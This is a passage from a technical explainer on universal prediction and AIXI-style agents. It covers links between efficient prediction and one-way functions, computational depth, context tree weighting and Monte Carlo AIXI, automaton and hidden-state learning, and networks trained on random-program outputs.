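Sampling a prediction can be less accurate than guessing the most likely symbol. If the next symbol is 1 with a probability of 2/3, a sampled prediction is right 5/9 of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), while always guessing 1 is right 2/3 of the time. To find the best guess, a learner can draw many samples and take the majority. Hirahara and Nanashima leave open whether anyone could build Hutter's ideal agent efficiently in Pessiland, because the agent must also plan, which requires solving optimisation problems that may remain hard there.

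The converse also holds. By the cryptographic argument, if an efficient learner could predict typical efficient functions even slightly better than guessing, one-way functions could not exist. The full predictor would therefore exist too.

### Computational depth

The inverter works on typical outputs, and an agent's history may not be typical. What decides the matter is the history's computational depth, which is

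depth of x = log2(1/Q^t(x)) − K(x).

The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to describe x with fast programs, and the second is the number needed without a time limit. Depth is therefore the number of bits that the time limit adds. A record of a million coin tosses is shallow, because no program, fast or slow, is much shorter than one that stores the record. The output of a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit key is shallow too, because its short program is also fast. The list of winners from ten thousand chess positions is deep. If no program is shorter than the 5,000-bit exhaustive search, and no fast program is shorter than the 15,000-bit stored copy, the list is about 10,000 bits deep.

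The extrapolator's running time grows exponentially with depth. An inverter fails on a small share γ of outputs, and it takes longer as γ shrinks. The outputs on which it fails form a rare set with a short definition, so each has a program about log2(1/γ) bits shorter than −log2 of its probability under Q^t. The inverter therefore fails only on histories of depth about log2(1/γ) or more. To be sure of handling a history of depth k, we need γ below 2^-k, which takes time polynomial in 2^k.

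Efficient processes almost never produce deep strings. For a short random program that runs for t steps, the probability of an output more than k bits deep is at most about t × 2^-k. So in Pessiland the extrapolator works in most environments that a short, fast process would produce. The time limit has to cover creating the environment as well as running it.

The guarantee doesn't extend to every environment. Suppose an environment repeatedly shows a random one of ten thousand fixed chess positions, followed by the winner under perfect play. Its program is fast because it only looks up each answer in a stored table. But a long history contains the whole table and is about 10,000 bits deep, so the extrapolator could need something like 2^10,000 steps.

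### A predictor for every short, fast source

In 2025 Hirahara and Nanashima removed the restriction to typical sources by assuming more. They assume that an efficient randomised algorithm can take any string x and time limit t and return a number between K(x) and K^t(x) plus a multiple of the logarithm of x's length. For the chess list, any answer between 5,000 and 15,000 bits would be acceptable.

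It isn't obvious that such estimates would help with prediction. One way to predict the next bit is to compare the estimated complexities of the history followed by 0 and the history followed by 1. If the true probabilities of 0 and 1 are 0.9 and 0.1, the two complexities should differ by only 3.2 bits, but the permitted error for a million-bit history is already some multiple of 20 bits. Before this work, it was an open question whether even an efficient algorithm for K^t would make Solomonoff's method efficient.

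The assumption holds in Heuristica, provided that the algorithms there signal failure instead of giving wrong answers. The 2023 and 2025 results differ only in this condition. There are no one-way functions if and only if some efficient algorithm computes K^t correctly for most random strings, though it may give wrong answers for the rest without signaling failure. The 2025 assumption is equivalent to having an algorithm that signals failure on the strings it can't handle. Nobody knows whether the first kind of algorithm always yields the second.

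| Assumption | Do one-way functions exist? | What one efficient algorithm can predict |
|---|---|---|
| NP problems are easy on average, with failures admitted | No | Every source with a short, fast program |
| An efficient algorithm estimates time-bounded complexity for every string | No | Every source with a short, fast program |
| One-way functions don't exist (this includes Pessiland) | No | Most sources that a short, fast process would generate |
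| One-way functions exist | Yes | Only some of the sources with short, fast programs |

If the encryption that protects bank accounts is secure, the assumptions in the first three rows are false. The theorems still show that cryptography is close to being the only obstacle to efficient universal prediction. If universal prediction is infeasible even for typical sources, then one-way functions exist.

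The main theorem concerns an unknown random program of s bits that generates a sequence within t steps. The predictor has to come within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of positions, so that no event's probability is off by more than ε there. Under the assumption, one algorithm does this for every such program in time polynomial in t. If each observation has n bits, the number of observations needed is about

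s × n² / (ε^6 × δ^5),

ignoring logarithmic factors. A second version needs only about

s / (ε² × δ)

observations, but its running time is t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ, and it must know the length of the sequence in advance. For a 1,000-bit source with ε and δ both at 0.1, the first formula gives 10^14 observations even if each is a single bit, and the second gives a million. Goldberg and colleagues list it as an open problem to combine the smaller number with the better running time.

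Any predictor, even one with unlimited time, needs at least about s/ε² + s/δ observations. The second term comes from a program that contains s/2 secret bits, prints them one at a time, and then prints zeros forever. As in Putnam's argument, we can choose each secret bit to be the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then fails s/2 times, and these failures make up a fraction δ or less of the sequence only if the sequence has at least s/(2δ) observations. The first term comes from a classification task known to need about s/ε² examples. If we hold δ fixed, at 10% say, the second version of the theorem implies that an efficient predictor would need at most a constant factor more data than the lower bound of s/ε² + s/δ.

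All this applies to sequences that the predictor observes but doesn't influence. If an agent chooses its actions by a short, fast rule, the agent and its environment together form one short, fast program, and the guarantee covers the history they produce. The guarantee doesn't obviously cover an agent that chooses its actions by running the predictor, because the predictor takes longer than the t steps allowed to the programs it predicts.

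### Advice and context

In the chess environment, the extrapolator has difficulty because it searches for a program that reproduces the entire history, including the table. A person would instead look back to the last time the same position came up and repeat the answer. That rule is short and fast, but a program can apply it only if it can read the history.

Hirahara and Nanashima build this into the predictor. They divide the sequence into blocks. The completed blocks become advice, which the random program can read but doesn't have to reproduce. The part of the current block seen so far is the context, which the program's output must begin with. The predictor finds a random program that fits the context, given the advice, and predicts the next symbol of that program's output.

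What now matters is the depth of each block given the earlier ones. Two facts keep this small:

1. The depth of the whole sequence is at most on the order of s, because a fast program of s bits generated it.
2. The depths of the blocks, each measured with the earlier blocks as advice, add up to no more than the depth of the whole sequence plus a multiple of log t for each block. This is a chain rule.

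The total depth across a source's blocks is therefore limited. In the chess environment, the 10,000 bits are revealed as the answers first appear, and after that each answer is in the advice. If there are about s/log t blocks, the average depth per block is on the order of log t, and all but a fraction δ of the blocks have a depth of at most 1/δ times the average. Since 2^(log t) = t, the running time on those blocks is t to a power proportional to 1/δ, which is polynomial in t for any fixed δ.

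The chain rule needs the assumption about estimating complexity. A similar rule always holds without a time limit, but the time-limited version would make it possible to break cryptography. For example, the 2,000-bit generator stretches a 128-bit key into a million bits, which can be split into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 bits. A fast program of about 2,128 bits can produce the whole output. If the time-limited chain rule held, fast programs could produce each block from the earlier ones using, on average, about 2 bits plus a multiple of log t. Truly random blocks would take 1,000 bits each. Sampling short programs would therefore distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which no efficient test is supposed to be able to do.

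Moving history into the advice adds some loss, because the program no longer has to account for that history. By the chain rule, the extra loss is at most a multiple of log t bits per block. Each block needs about log t / (ε²δ) symbols to make this loss negligible per symbol. There are s/log t blocks, so log t cancels and the total is about s/(ε²δ) observations. For our 1,000-bit source and a running time of a billion steps, log2 t is about 30, which gives about 33 blocks of 30,000 symbols.

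If δ is 0.1, a running time of "t to a power proportional to 1/δ" could mean t^10, which is 10^90 steps when t is a billion. The first version of the theorem avoids such powers by merging blocks. At least three quarters of the blocks are shallow enough to handle quickly. Joining neighbouring shallow blocks at least halves the number of blocks, and three quarters of the new blocks are again shallow because they share the same total depth. After about log2(1/δ) rounds, all but a fraction δ of the original blocks have been shallow at some stage. The predictor can't compute depth, so it uses estimates from the algorithm behind the chain rule, and these estimates require most of the extra observations.

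### Prediction and block-by-block compression

Hirahara and Nanashima also prove a result that needs no assumption about which world we live in. It concerns prequential compression, which compresses a sequence one block at a time using only fast programs that can consult the earlier blocks. The best possible average length for the whole sequence is the source's entropy, which a code can reach only if it matches the true probabilities. They show that an efficient algorithm can predict a source's next bit, to any fixed accuracy and at any fixed share of positions below 100%, if and only if prequential compression can come within any fixed fraction of a bit per symbol of the entropy.

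One direction is familiar, since a good predictor can give likely blocks short codewords. For the other, the paper constructs a predictor that uses the advice-and-context idea without an inverter:

1. Cut the past into blocks of a fixed length, say 20 bits, and treat the completed blocks as advice.
2. Run random programs that can read the advice until one prints the bits of the current block so far.
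3. Predict the next bit of that program's output.

A random program may contain the bits it has to print, so step 2 takes at most about a constant times 2^20 tries. Because the block length is fixed, the procedure runs in polynomial time.

With suitable settings for block length and running time, this single procedure can predict a source to every fixed accuracy if any efficient algorithm can. If time-bounded complexity is easy to estimate, the procedure predicts every source that has a short, fast program, even if no one ever proves that the estimation is easy.

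Searching for predictors by running random programs on each block would be useless in practice, because the universal machine introduces a large constant. As a rough calculation, if the best rival has a 1,000-bit program, the random programs have to find an equivalent afresh in every block. For those 1,000 bits to add only 0.1 bits per symbol, the blocks need to be 10,000 bits long, and the number of tries can then reach 2^10,000. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier observed in 2018 that deep networks, by contrast, compress their training data well block by block in practice.

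The theorem also does not provide a test for whether an environment is predictable, because no efficient compressor can distinguish the output of a good pseudorandom generator from noise.

### Predicting labels only

An agent may not need to predict everything it observes. Suppose a lamp turns on whenever the light outside falls below some unknown level. To predict the lamp, the agent has to learn the level, but it doesn't have to forecast the weather.

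Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, study this kind of problem. In each of T rounds, the learner sees an input, predicts a label of 0 or 1, and then learns the correct label. Any process that a polynomial-time program can simulate may generate the inputs, with any dependence between rounds, and the learner doesn't know which process it is. The conditions are on the labels:

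- One fixed function assigns them, and it can't change in response to the inputs or the predictions.
- The function belongs to a class that the learner knows.
- The learner has a procedure that finds a function in the class to fit any given set of labelled examples.
- The class has a small VC dimension.

The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. For the lamp, the class contains one function for each threshold light level. A single input can get either label, depending on the threshold. With two inputs, no function turns the lamp on at the brighter one and off at the darker one, so the dimension is 1. The class of all intervals on a line has dimension 2, since an interval can pick out any subset of two points but can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one.

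If the dimension is d, a single algorithm predicts with a share of mistakes that approaches zero as T grows, for every such process and every function in the class. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in T^d and in the time the process takes.

This doesn't break cryptography, even though a pseudorandom generator may produce the inputs, because the learner never predicts them. If a pseudorandom function assigns the labels, the VC dimension of the function class protects cryptography instead. A class of 2^128 functions, one for each key, can have a VC dimension of up to 128, and when the number of rounds T is a million, T^128 is 10^768.

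The learner gets by without knowing the process because it can simulate all of them at once. It draws artificial input sequences by running random programs, much as Q^t does. Ignoring constant factors, the expected number of mistakes is at most

d × log T + d × T/N + d × k + k × T / log(1 + N/T).

Here N is the number of artificial sequences, and k measures, in bits, how far the simulator is from the true process. The time-bounded complexity of the process limits k. An adversarial process could force a mistake in every round by always showing a light level halfway between those that the learner has already ruled out, but it would have to contain the digits of the true level, and a program of k bits has room for only about k of them.

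The last term of the bound makes the result much weaker than it sounds. For the lamp, with d = 1, a process with k = 100, and a million rounds, the bound is about 120 mistakes if the learner has unlimited artificial sequences, because the last term vanishes. With a trillion sequences, log2(1 + N/T) is about 20, so the last term is five million, more than the number of rounds. Reducing it to 10% of the rounds would require N/T to be about 2^1000. If the learner can generate only T² sequences, this happens when T itself is about 2^1000. Voitovych and colleagues prove that this trade-off between the number of sequences and the quality of the simulator is essentially unavoidable. They also prove that if no function in the class fits the labels perfectly, learning from the simulator can be impossible, even if the simulator is perfect and the dimension is 1.

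A conditional simulator, which can continue any given history, removes both problems. The learner then makes at most about √(d × T × (1 + k)) more mistakes than the best function in the class, which for the lamp is 10,000 in a million rounds. The running time is polynomial in T and d, given a procedure for finding the best-fitting function. But continuing an arbitrary history under a universal simulator is universal extrapolation again, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist. Efficient conditional simulators exist for narrower families of processes, such as linear dynamical systems, in which each state is a fixed matrix times the previous state plus random noise.

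## Which kinds of environment can be learned efficiently?

Cryptography prevents efficient universal prediction because some short, fast programs contain a secret key, and their output is hard to predict without it. An agent can avoid this problem by considering only a narrower class of environment models, and for some classes it can compute the exact mixture efficiently. But it loses any guarantee for environments outside the class.

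### Context trees

A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. We check the latest bit and, depending on its value, either stop or check the bit before it, and so on up to a maximum depth. The place where we stop, called a leaf, gives the probability that the next bit is 1.

A tree of depth at most d is either a leaf or a branching point with two trees below it, each of depth at most d − 1. So the number of trees of depth at most d is the square of the number for d − 1, plus one. The entry *Number of binary trees of height less than or equal to n* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives 26 trees for depth 3, 458,330 for depth 5 and about 3.8 × 10^90 for depth 9.

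Context tree weighting (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) computes the mixture over all these trees without listing them. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) adapted it to agents by adding actions to the history as bits that the trees can use for prediction but don't predict.

Take the lamp again, after six presses and the observations 010101, and allow trees of depth 2. The latest bit before each observation is the action, and the bit before that is the lamp's previous state. A leaf that has seen a zeros and b ones gives the next bit a probability of (b + ½)/(a + b + 1) of being 1. Three zeros in a row therefore have a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6, or 5/16. The algorithm computes such a probability at every node, for the bits that followed that context, and then works upwards:

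value of a node = ½ × (probability of its bits if the tree stops here) + ½ × (value of one branch × value of the other).

At the maximum depth, the value is just the probability of the bits.

| Node | Observations in this context | Probability if the tree stops here | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed, lamp was lit | 000 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Pressed, lamp was dark | 111 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Pressed | 010101 | 5/1024 | 105/2048 |
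| Waited | none | 1 | 1 |
| Root (any context) | 010101 | 5/1024 | 115/4096 |

The value at the root is exactly the probability that the mixture of all five depth-2 trees assigns to the history. Multiplying the values of two branches covers every pairing of a tree on one side with a tree on the other, so one multiplication replaces a long sum. The factors of ½ act as a simplicity prior because they halve a tree's weight at each node where it could either stop or branch.

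A new bit changes only the nodes on its path from the root. At depth 5, an update therefore involves six nodes instead of 458,330 trees.

If the agent presses a seventh time, this mixture gives a dark lamp a probability of 82.6%. If the agent waits, it gives exactly 50%, whereas the mixture of programs A, B and C gave 94.2%. Restricting the class to trees has changed which models count as simple. Program A, in which the action makes no difference, is shorter than B, in which only pressing changes the lamp, but as trees they have the same shape because a tree must check the action before it can reach the lamp's previous state.

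The error bound has the same form as before. If a tree with fixed probabilities generates n observations, the mixture's excess log loss is at most the length of the tree's code plus, for each leaf, about ½ log2(n / number of leaves) + 1 bits. For the lamp's four-leaf tree, the bound is about 43 bits over a million observations.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues combined context trees with approximate planning to build what they called the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Exact planning goes through every possible future. Their agent samples futures instead:

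1. Starting from the present, follow the futures explored so far, preferring actions that have done well or that few simulations have tried.
2. Draw each observation and reward at random from the mixture's predictions.
3. On reaching a situation that no simulation has visited, choose random actions until a fixed number of steps ahead.
4. Use the total reward to update the estimates along the path, and start again.

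After enough simulations, the agent took the action with the highest estimated value. While learning, it also sometimes acted at random, because it couldn't plan far enough ahead to work out the full value of exploring.

The agent came close to the best possible play on eight small test problems. In Tiger, for example, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Listening loses the agent 1 point and correctly indicates where the tiger is 85% of the time. Opening the door to the gold earns 10 points, and opening the door to the tiger loses 100.

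| Problem | Steps of experience | Planning time per action | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger (the agent must also stand up) | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random play | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
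| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The agent did at least as well as two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. Most of its performance seems to come from the learned model. When Veness and colleagues replaced the planner with a cruder one that compared only the choices for the next action, scores hardly changed on most problems, although the average score in Extended Tiger fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

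Five million steps is a lot of experience for a poker game with three cards. A harder test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. After 250,000 steps it avoided walls, looked for food and ran from ghosts, but it hadn't learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

Veness and colleagues expected their agent to do poorly where no tree of limited depth predicts well, and to need prohibitive amounts of experience where only a large tree does. They thought it unrealistic to apply it to real images or sound. The agent also can't learn some very simple environments. Suppose the lamp is lit whenever the total number of presses is a multiple of three. At two bits per step, a tree with a depth of 96 bits covers only the last 48 steps, so after 48 waits in a row it covers no presses. If the lamp is dark then, the tree can't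 predict whether the next press will light it.

### Successors

One remedy is to let the trees branch on any yes-or-no question about the history, such as whether the number of presses is a multiple of three. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) used such trees in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*. With D questions, the exact mixture covers 2^(2^D) models, and an update still takes time proportional to D. A person can also add new models while the agent runs by supplying new questions.

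Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested their method on controlling an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people, where it did far better than two methods based on decision trees. However, they acted as the expert themselves, putting more useful questions into each new model. They acknowledge that this approach shifts much of the learning onto the person.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that works without planning. It uses context trees to predict the total reward that will follow each action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. On three of the 2011 problems, it earned more reward than Monte Carlo AIXI in the same limited computing time, although Monte Carlo AIXI can reach optimal play with far more computation.

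Predicting rewards directly can mislead an agent, because rewards depend on its later actions as well as on the environment. Kim and Lee construct a case in which the agent learns from the record of a clumsy player. One opening move would lead to the highest reward if played correctly, but the player usually makes a mistake later and misses the reward. The agent concludes that the opening is bad and avoids it, whereas an agent with a model of the environment would see how to follow it up.

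Other work has changed the trees or their prior. *Approximate learning of parsimonious Bayesian context trees* (2024) groups similar contexts together to handle larger vocabularies, but requires approximate inference. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) allows a wider choice of priors and keeps the calculation exact. These extensions are useful, but the model class remains narrow. Fifteen years after Monte Carlo AIXI, its successors still use some of the same toy problems.

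### Finite-state environments

A finite automaton can count presses where a context tree can't. It has a fixed set of states, and each action moves it from one state to another. The three-press lamp needs only three states: lit, dark with two presses to go, and dark with one press to go.

If an agent can only study a fixed record, finding the smallest automaton consistent with it is NP-hard, as E. Mark Gold proved in 1978. *Minimum Inferred Finite State Automaton* (2016) describes this problem for machines that return an output for each input, as an environment does. The problem remains NP-hard even if the record consists of the successive stages of a single history, as an agent's does.

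Accepting a somewhat larger automaton doesn't help. *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth, 1993) shows that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton with fewer than s^k states, where s is the smallest possible number and k is any constant. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2014) strengthens this result by ruling out a guarantee within a factor of almost n of the smallest, where n is the size of the record. An automaton that simply stores the record already achieves a factor of about n.

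Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that, if standard encryption such as RSA is secure, no efficient learner can predict the behaviour of every small automaton from labelled examples alone, even with some other kind of model. In their construction, a small automaton contains the private key and decrypts messages. It has little memory, but each input repeats the encrypted message many times, so the automaton can read one bit it needs on each pass. Anyone can make labelled examples by encrypting known bits with the public key, so a learner that could predict the labels of new examples would break the encryption.

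### Learning by experiment

An agent that can run its own experiments is in a much better position. In 1987 Dana Angluin gave a polynomial-time algorithm that learns any finite automaton from two sources: experiments, in which the learner chooses a series of actions and sees the result, and counterexamples, which show where its current model is wrong. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later reduced the number of experiments. On the three-press lamp, with P for press and W for wait, the method works as follows:

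1. The lamp is lit at the start, dark after P and lit after W. There are at least two states, lit and dark.
2. From the dark state, both PP and PW leave the lamp dark. The smallest model that fits has two states, and the first press turns the lamp off for good.
3. A counterexample arrives: after PPP, the lamp is lit. The model had treated P and PP as the same state, but one more press lights the lamp only after PP. "Press once more and look" becomes a standard test.
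4. The learner applies the test to every situation it has reached.

| Actions so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| None | lit | dark |
| P | dark | dark |
| PP | dark | lit |
| PPP | lit | dark |

The row for PPP matches the first row, so three presses return the lamp to its starting state. The same test shows that waiting never changes the state, and the model is now correct.

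Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so learning an environment with n states requires at most n − 1 counterexamples. With k actions and counterexamples of up to m steps, the number of experiments is on the order of kn² + n log m. For two actions and 1,000 states, that is a few million experiments.

This doesn't contradict the hardness results. Gold's problem is hard because of gaps in the record. It is easy if the record covers every string up to a sufficient length, but Pitt and Warmuth note that Angluin proved it NP-hard if even a small fraction is missing. Experiments let the learner fill the gaps that matter. Kearns and Valiant's argument doesn't apply to a learner that can experiment, because someone without the private key can make labelled examples but can't answer questions the learner chooses. Choosing the questions isn't enough to make programs in general efficiently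 learnable, because a pseudorandom function, unlike a small automaton, can't be learned efficiently even that way.

Angluin's learner restarts the environment before each experiment, which an agent in the world usually can't do. Rivest and Schapire replaced the restart with a homing sequence, a series of actions whose results reveal which state the environment ends up in. For the three-press lamp, two presses are enough. If the agent sees "dark, dark", the next press will light the lamp. "Dark, lit" means the lamp has just completed a cycle, and "lit, dark" means it is two presses away from lighting again. The agent can find such a sequence as it learns, but only if it can get from any state to any other. If a door locks behind it, for example, it can't go back to finish exploring.

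### Hidden states and noise

Random noise makes hidden states much harder to learn. Suppose an environment prints 100 random bits and then a label showing whether a secret subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. An automaton with about 200 states can do this, since it only needs to remember its position and whether the count so far is odd or even. Without noise, the learner can find the subset quickly by solving linear equations. If the environment flips 10% of the labels at random, the equations contradict one another and the method fails.

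This problem is called learning parity with noise, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that it is hard. An efficient learner for all random automata of this kind would solve it. The obstacle is computing time rather than data, because Naoki Abe and Manfred Warmuth showed that a polynomial number of samples contains enough information.

If the agent can set the 100 bits itself, the problem becomes easy again. To find out whether a bit is in the subset, it sets that bit to 1 and the rest to 0, runs the experiment 25 times, and takes the majority label. After doing this for every bit, a total of 2,500 experiments, it almost certainly knows the whole subset. Acting gives the agent no such advantage if the environment picks the bits.

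Efficient algorithms therefore need conditions that exclude hidden parities. In 2009, Daniel Hsu, Sham Kakade and Tong Zhang gave a polynomial-time method for learning hidden Markov models, which are random environments with hidden states and no actions. The method mainly requires that no state's observation probabilities are a weighted combination of those of other states. The parity environment violates this condition because its next bit is a fair coin toss whether the count so far is odd or even.

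When the agent can act, such an environment is a partially observed Markov decision process. Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi (2022) studied the observable ones, in which different beliefs about the hidden state always lead to noticeably different predictions of the next observation. Each observation corrects part of any error in the agent's belief. After a fairly short time, the agent's initial belief hardly matters, so the agent can ignore older history, much as a context tree does.

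Their learning algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a size of 1,000, a running time of n^(log2 n) is about 10^30 steps. They also proved that planning in these environments can't be much faster, but the proof assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The proof therefore no longer rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has shown that one exists.

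The three-press lamp isn't observable in this sense, because its two dark states look the same. But its transitions between states are deterministic, and in 2020 Chi Jin and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for hidden-state environments with that property.

### The costs of acting

An agent that has learned its environment still has to plan. Leike and Hutter (2017) collect the standard results in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. If the agent can see the state, it can plan in polynomial time. If the state is hidden, deciding whether any policy can get more than a given reward is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as every problem in NP. This is true even if actions only gather information and never change the hidden state. No algorithm can solve the planning problem in general over an unlimited future.

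Exploring an environment can also be harder than predicting it. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi showed in 2024, under a cryptographic assumption, that some environments cannot be explored efficiently, even by an agent that can use a solver for the matching prediction problem.

A door with a combination lock shows the difficulty without any cryptography. Suppose the door opens only after a particular sequence of 40 steps, each a press or a wait, and any mistake sends the agent back to the beginning. The lock is an automaton with about 40 states, and Angluin's algorithm could learn it quickly if given the correct code as a single counterexample. Without that counterexample, the agent has about 10^12 codes to try. A predictor that always predicts the door will stay shut will almost never be wrong, but an agent rewarded only for opening it will probably earn nothing for hundreds of billions of attempts.

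## Can a trained network stand in for the search?

Levin search starts afresh with every new environment, whereas amortised inference does the heavy computation once, in training. A neural network trains on the output of many programs. It then predicts a new sequence with a fixed amount of computation per symbol, without running any programs.

### Learning the mixture from samples

The training procedure is short:

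1. Draw a program by tossing coins, so that each program of L bits comes up with a probability of 2^-L.
2. Run the program and record its output.
3. Adjust the network's parameters slightly to reduce its log loss on that output.
4. Repeat with a new program.

The simplicity prior enters through the training data, where short programs turn up more often. Nobody has to measure a program's length or work out which programs fit a history. Suppose we train a network on lamp histories from programs A, B and C, drawn in proportion to their weights. Of every 137 histories that begin with six presses and the observations 010101, 128 come from A, eight from B and one from C. If the agent then waits, the lamp is dark in 129 of them and lit in eight. A network that gives a dark lamp a probability of 50% loses 1 bit on average, and one that gives it 99% loses 0.40 bits. The lowest possible average is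 0.32 bits, which a network reaches by giving a dark lamp the same probability as the mixture does, 129/137 or 94.2%.

The same holds for any collection of programs. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) explains that the mixture is the only predictor with the lowest expected log loss, so perfect training would have to produce it. This assumes that the network is large enough to represent the mixture and that training finds the right parameters. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new sequence only through its internal activity.

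We can check how closely a trained network matches the exact mixture in cases where we know how to compute that mixture. One case is a coin whose bias changes at unknown moments, so a predictor has to work out both the current bias and when it last changed. Genewein and colleagues report that trained networks came within about 0.01 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) of the exact calculation over 256 tosses.

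Amortisation can also replace a search that is too slow to repeat. In another experiment in the review, a network learned to evaluate chess positions from ten million games, using scores from the engine Stockfish. It then played strong chess without any explicit search, although it had never seen most of the positions it met. Even with 270 million parameters, it didn't fully match Stockfish.

### Random programs as training data

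Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues were the first to train networks on the output of a universal machine, in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They used a tiny programming language with seven equally likely instructions, so each additional instruction divides a program's probability by seven and counts as about 2.8 bits. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells, and printed at most 256 symbols. If a program's output ended early, the loss was calculated only up to that point. As the limits on steps, memory and output grow, the distribution of outputs approaches the exact Solomonoff prior.

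"Learning Universal Predictors" compared five architectures. Four were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward: a plain one, one with an added stack, one with an added tape, and the LSTM, which is designed to remember for longer. The fifth was the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which can look back at every earlier symbol directly. Each architecture came in three sizes, ranging from about 6,500 to 4.7 million parameters for the Transformer, and trained on 64 million sequences. For comparison, some networks trained on context-tree sources, for which context tree weighting gives the exact mixture, or on 15 algorithmic tasks such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers.

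| Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Context-tree sources | New sources of the same kind | The largest Transformer and LSTM matched the exact mixture |
| Algorithmic tasks | The same tasks | The largest Transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Random programs | New random programs | Larger networks lost fewer bits |
| Random programs | Algorithmic tasks | Transformers gained most, but the gain in accuracy was small |
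| Random programs | Context-tree sources | LSTMs gained most |

Nobody can compute the exact mixture's loss on the random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used an upper bound, the length of the program that generated each sequence after removing redundant instructions. Every architecture had a lower loss than this bound, even though the networks never saw the programs. But many programs can print the same output, so the exact mixture's loss may be far below the bound, and we can't infer from this comparison how close the networks came to it.

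Only about one program in 5,000 printed anything without an obvious repeating pattern. At that rate, the 64 million training sequences would include about 13,000 such outputs. A sampler that favours more promising combinations of instructions raised the share 137-fold, but the networks in the reported results weren't trained on its output. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that such a sampler can remain universal, the main condition being that every program keeps some chance of being drawn. Its output then has the same distribution as the output of random programs on some other universal machine, so choosing a sampler amounts to choosing a machine and involves the same freedom.

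The networks failed most clearly on longer sequences. All of them had trained on sequences of at most 256 symbols. When the test sequences ran to 1,024, the Transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after step 256, while the LSTMs held up best. Context tree weighting has no such length limit. The theory gives no guarantee for inputs unlike the training data, so a network that matches the mixture for 256 steps may not match it after that.

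These programs also took no input, so the networks learned to predict a sequence but not how an environment responds to actions. Genewein and colleagues describe an agent called AdA that applies the same training principle to acting. AdA trained on a vast set of generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, then adapted to new tasks in a few attempts. This is good evidence that amortisation works for agents, but the tasks all came from one simulated world rather than from random programs.

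### Choosing better programs

Researchers have since looked for more useful programs to train on. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) extended the approach to real-world data. Networks trained first on the output of random computations learned faster from real data and generalised better.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed sampler with a second network, a generator that writes programs for a universal machine. The learner predicts the programs' output, and the two networks improve together from random starting parameters. The generator earns a reward when a program's output would change the learner's parameters in the same direction as its progress so far. This favours programs that the learner hasn't mastered but seems able to learn. Rewarding the generator for programs that are hard to predict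 would fail, because random bytes are as hard to predict as any output can be and the learner gains nothing from them.

Among 164 million programs drawn at random, Cowsik and colleagues found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The generator had produced examples of all of these by round 512 of training, whereas random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner never trained on text, images, speech or music, but its predictions of them improved steadily with more computation. They improved much more slowly with random sampling.

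The learner also picked up new tasks from examples. Given pairs of numbers with their sums, it first guessed common bytes, then copied earlier ones. After about four examples, it began to add the lower half of each number's binary digits correctly, and after eight, the upper half too. Networks trained on randomly sampled programs showed little of this ability.

All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so we don't know whether the advantage persists at larger sizes. Training on a more specialised source, sentences from random artificial grammars, gave better predictions of text and code but worse ones of images and sound. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) takes specialisation further by searching for a Python program whose output prepares a network for one dataset. These methods replace the original simplicity prior with one that suits the data better. The experiments therefore support training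 on programs more than they support the weights of 2^-L.

Language models train on human writing instead of random programs, but they can be surprisingly general. According to Genewein and colleagues, a model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text compressed image data to 48% of its original size, compared with 62% for PNG. However, these figures exclude the model's own size. With that included, the model did worse than standard compressors on a gigabyte of data.

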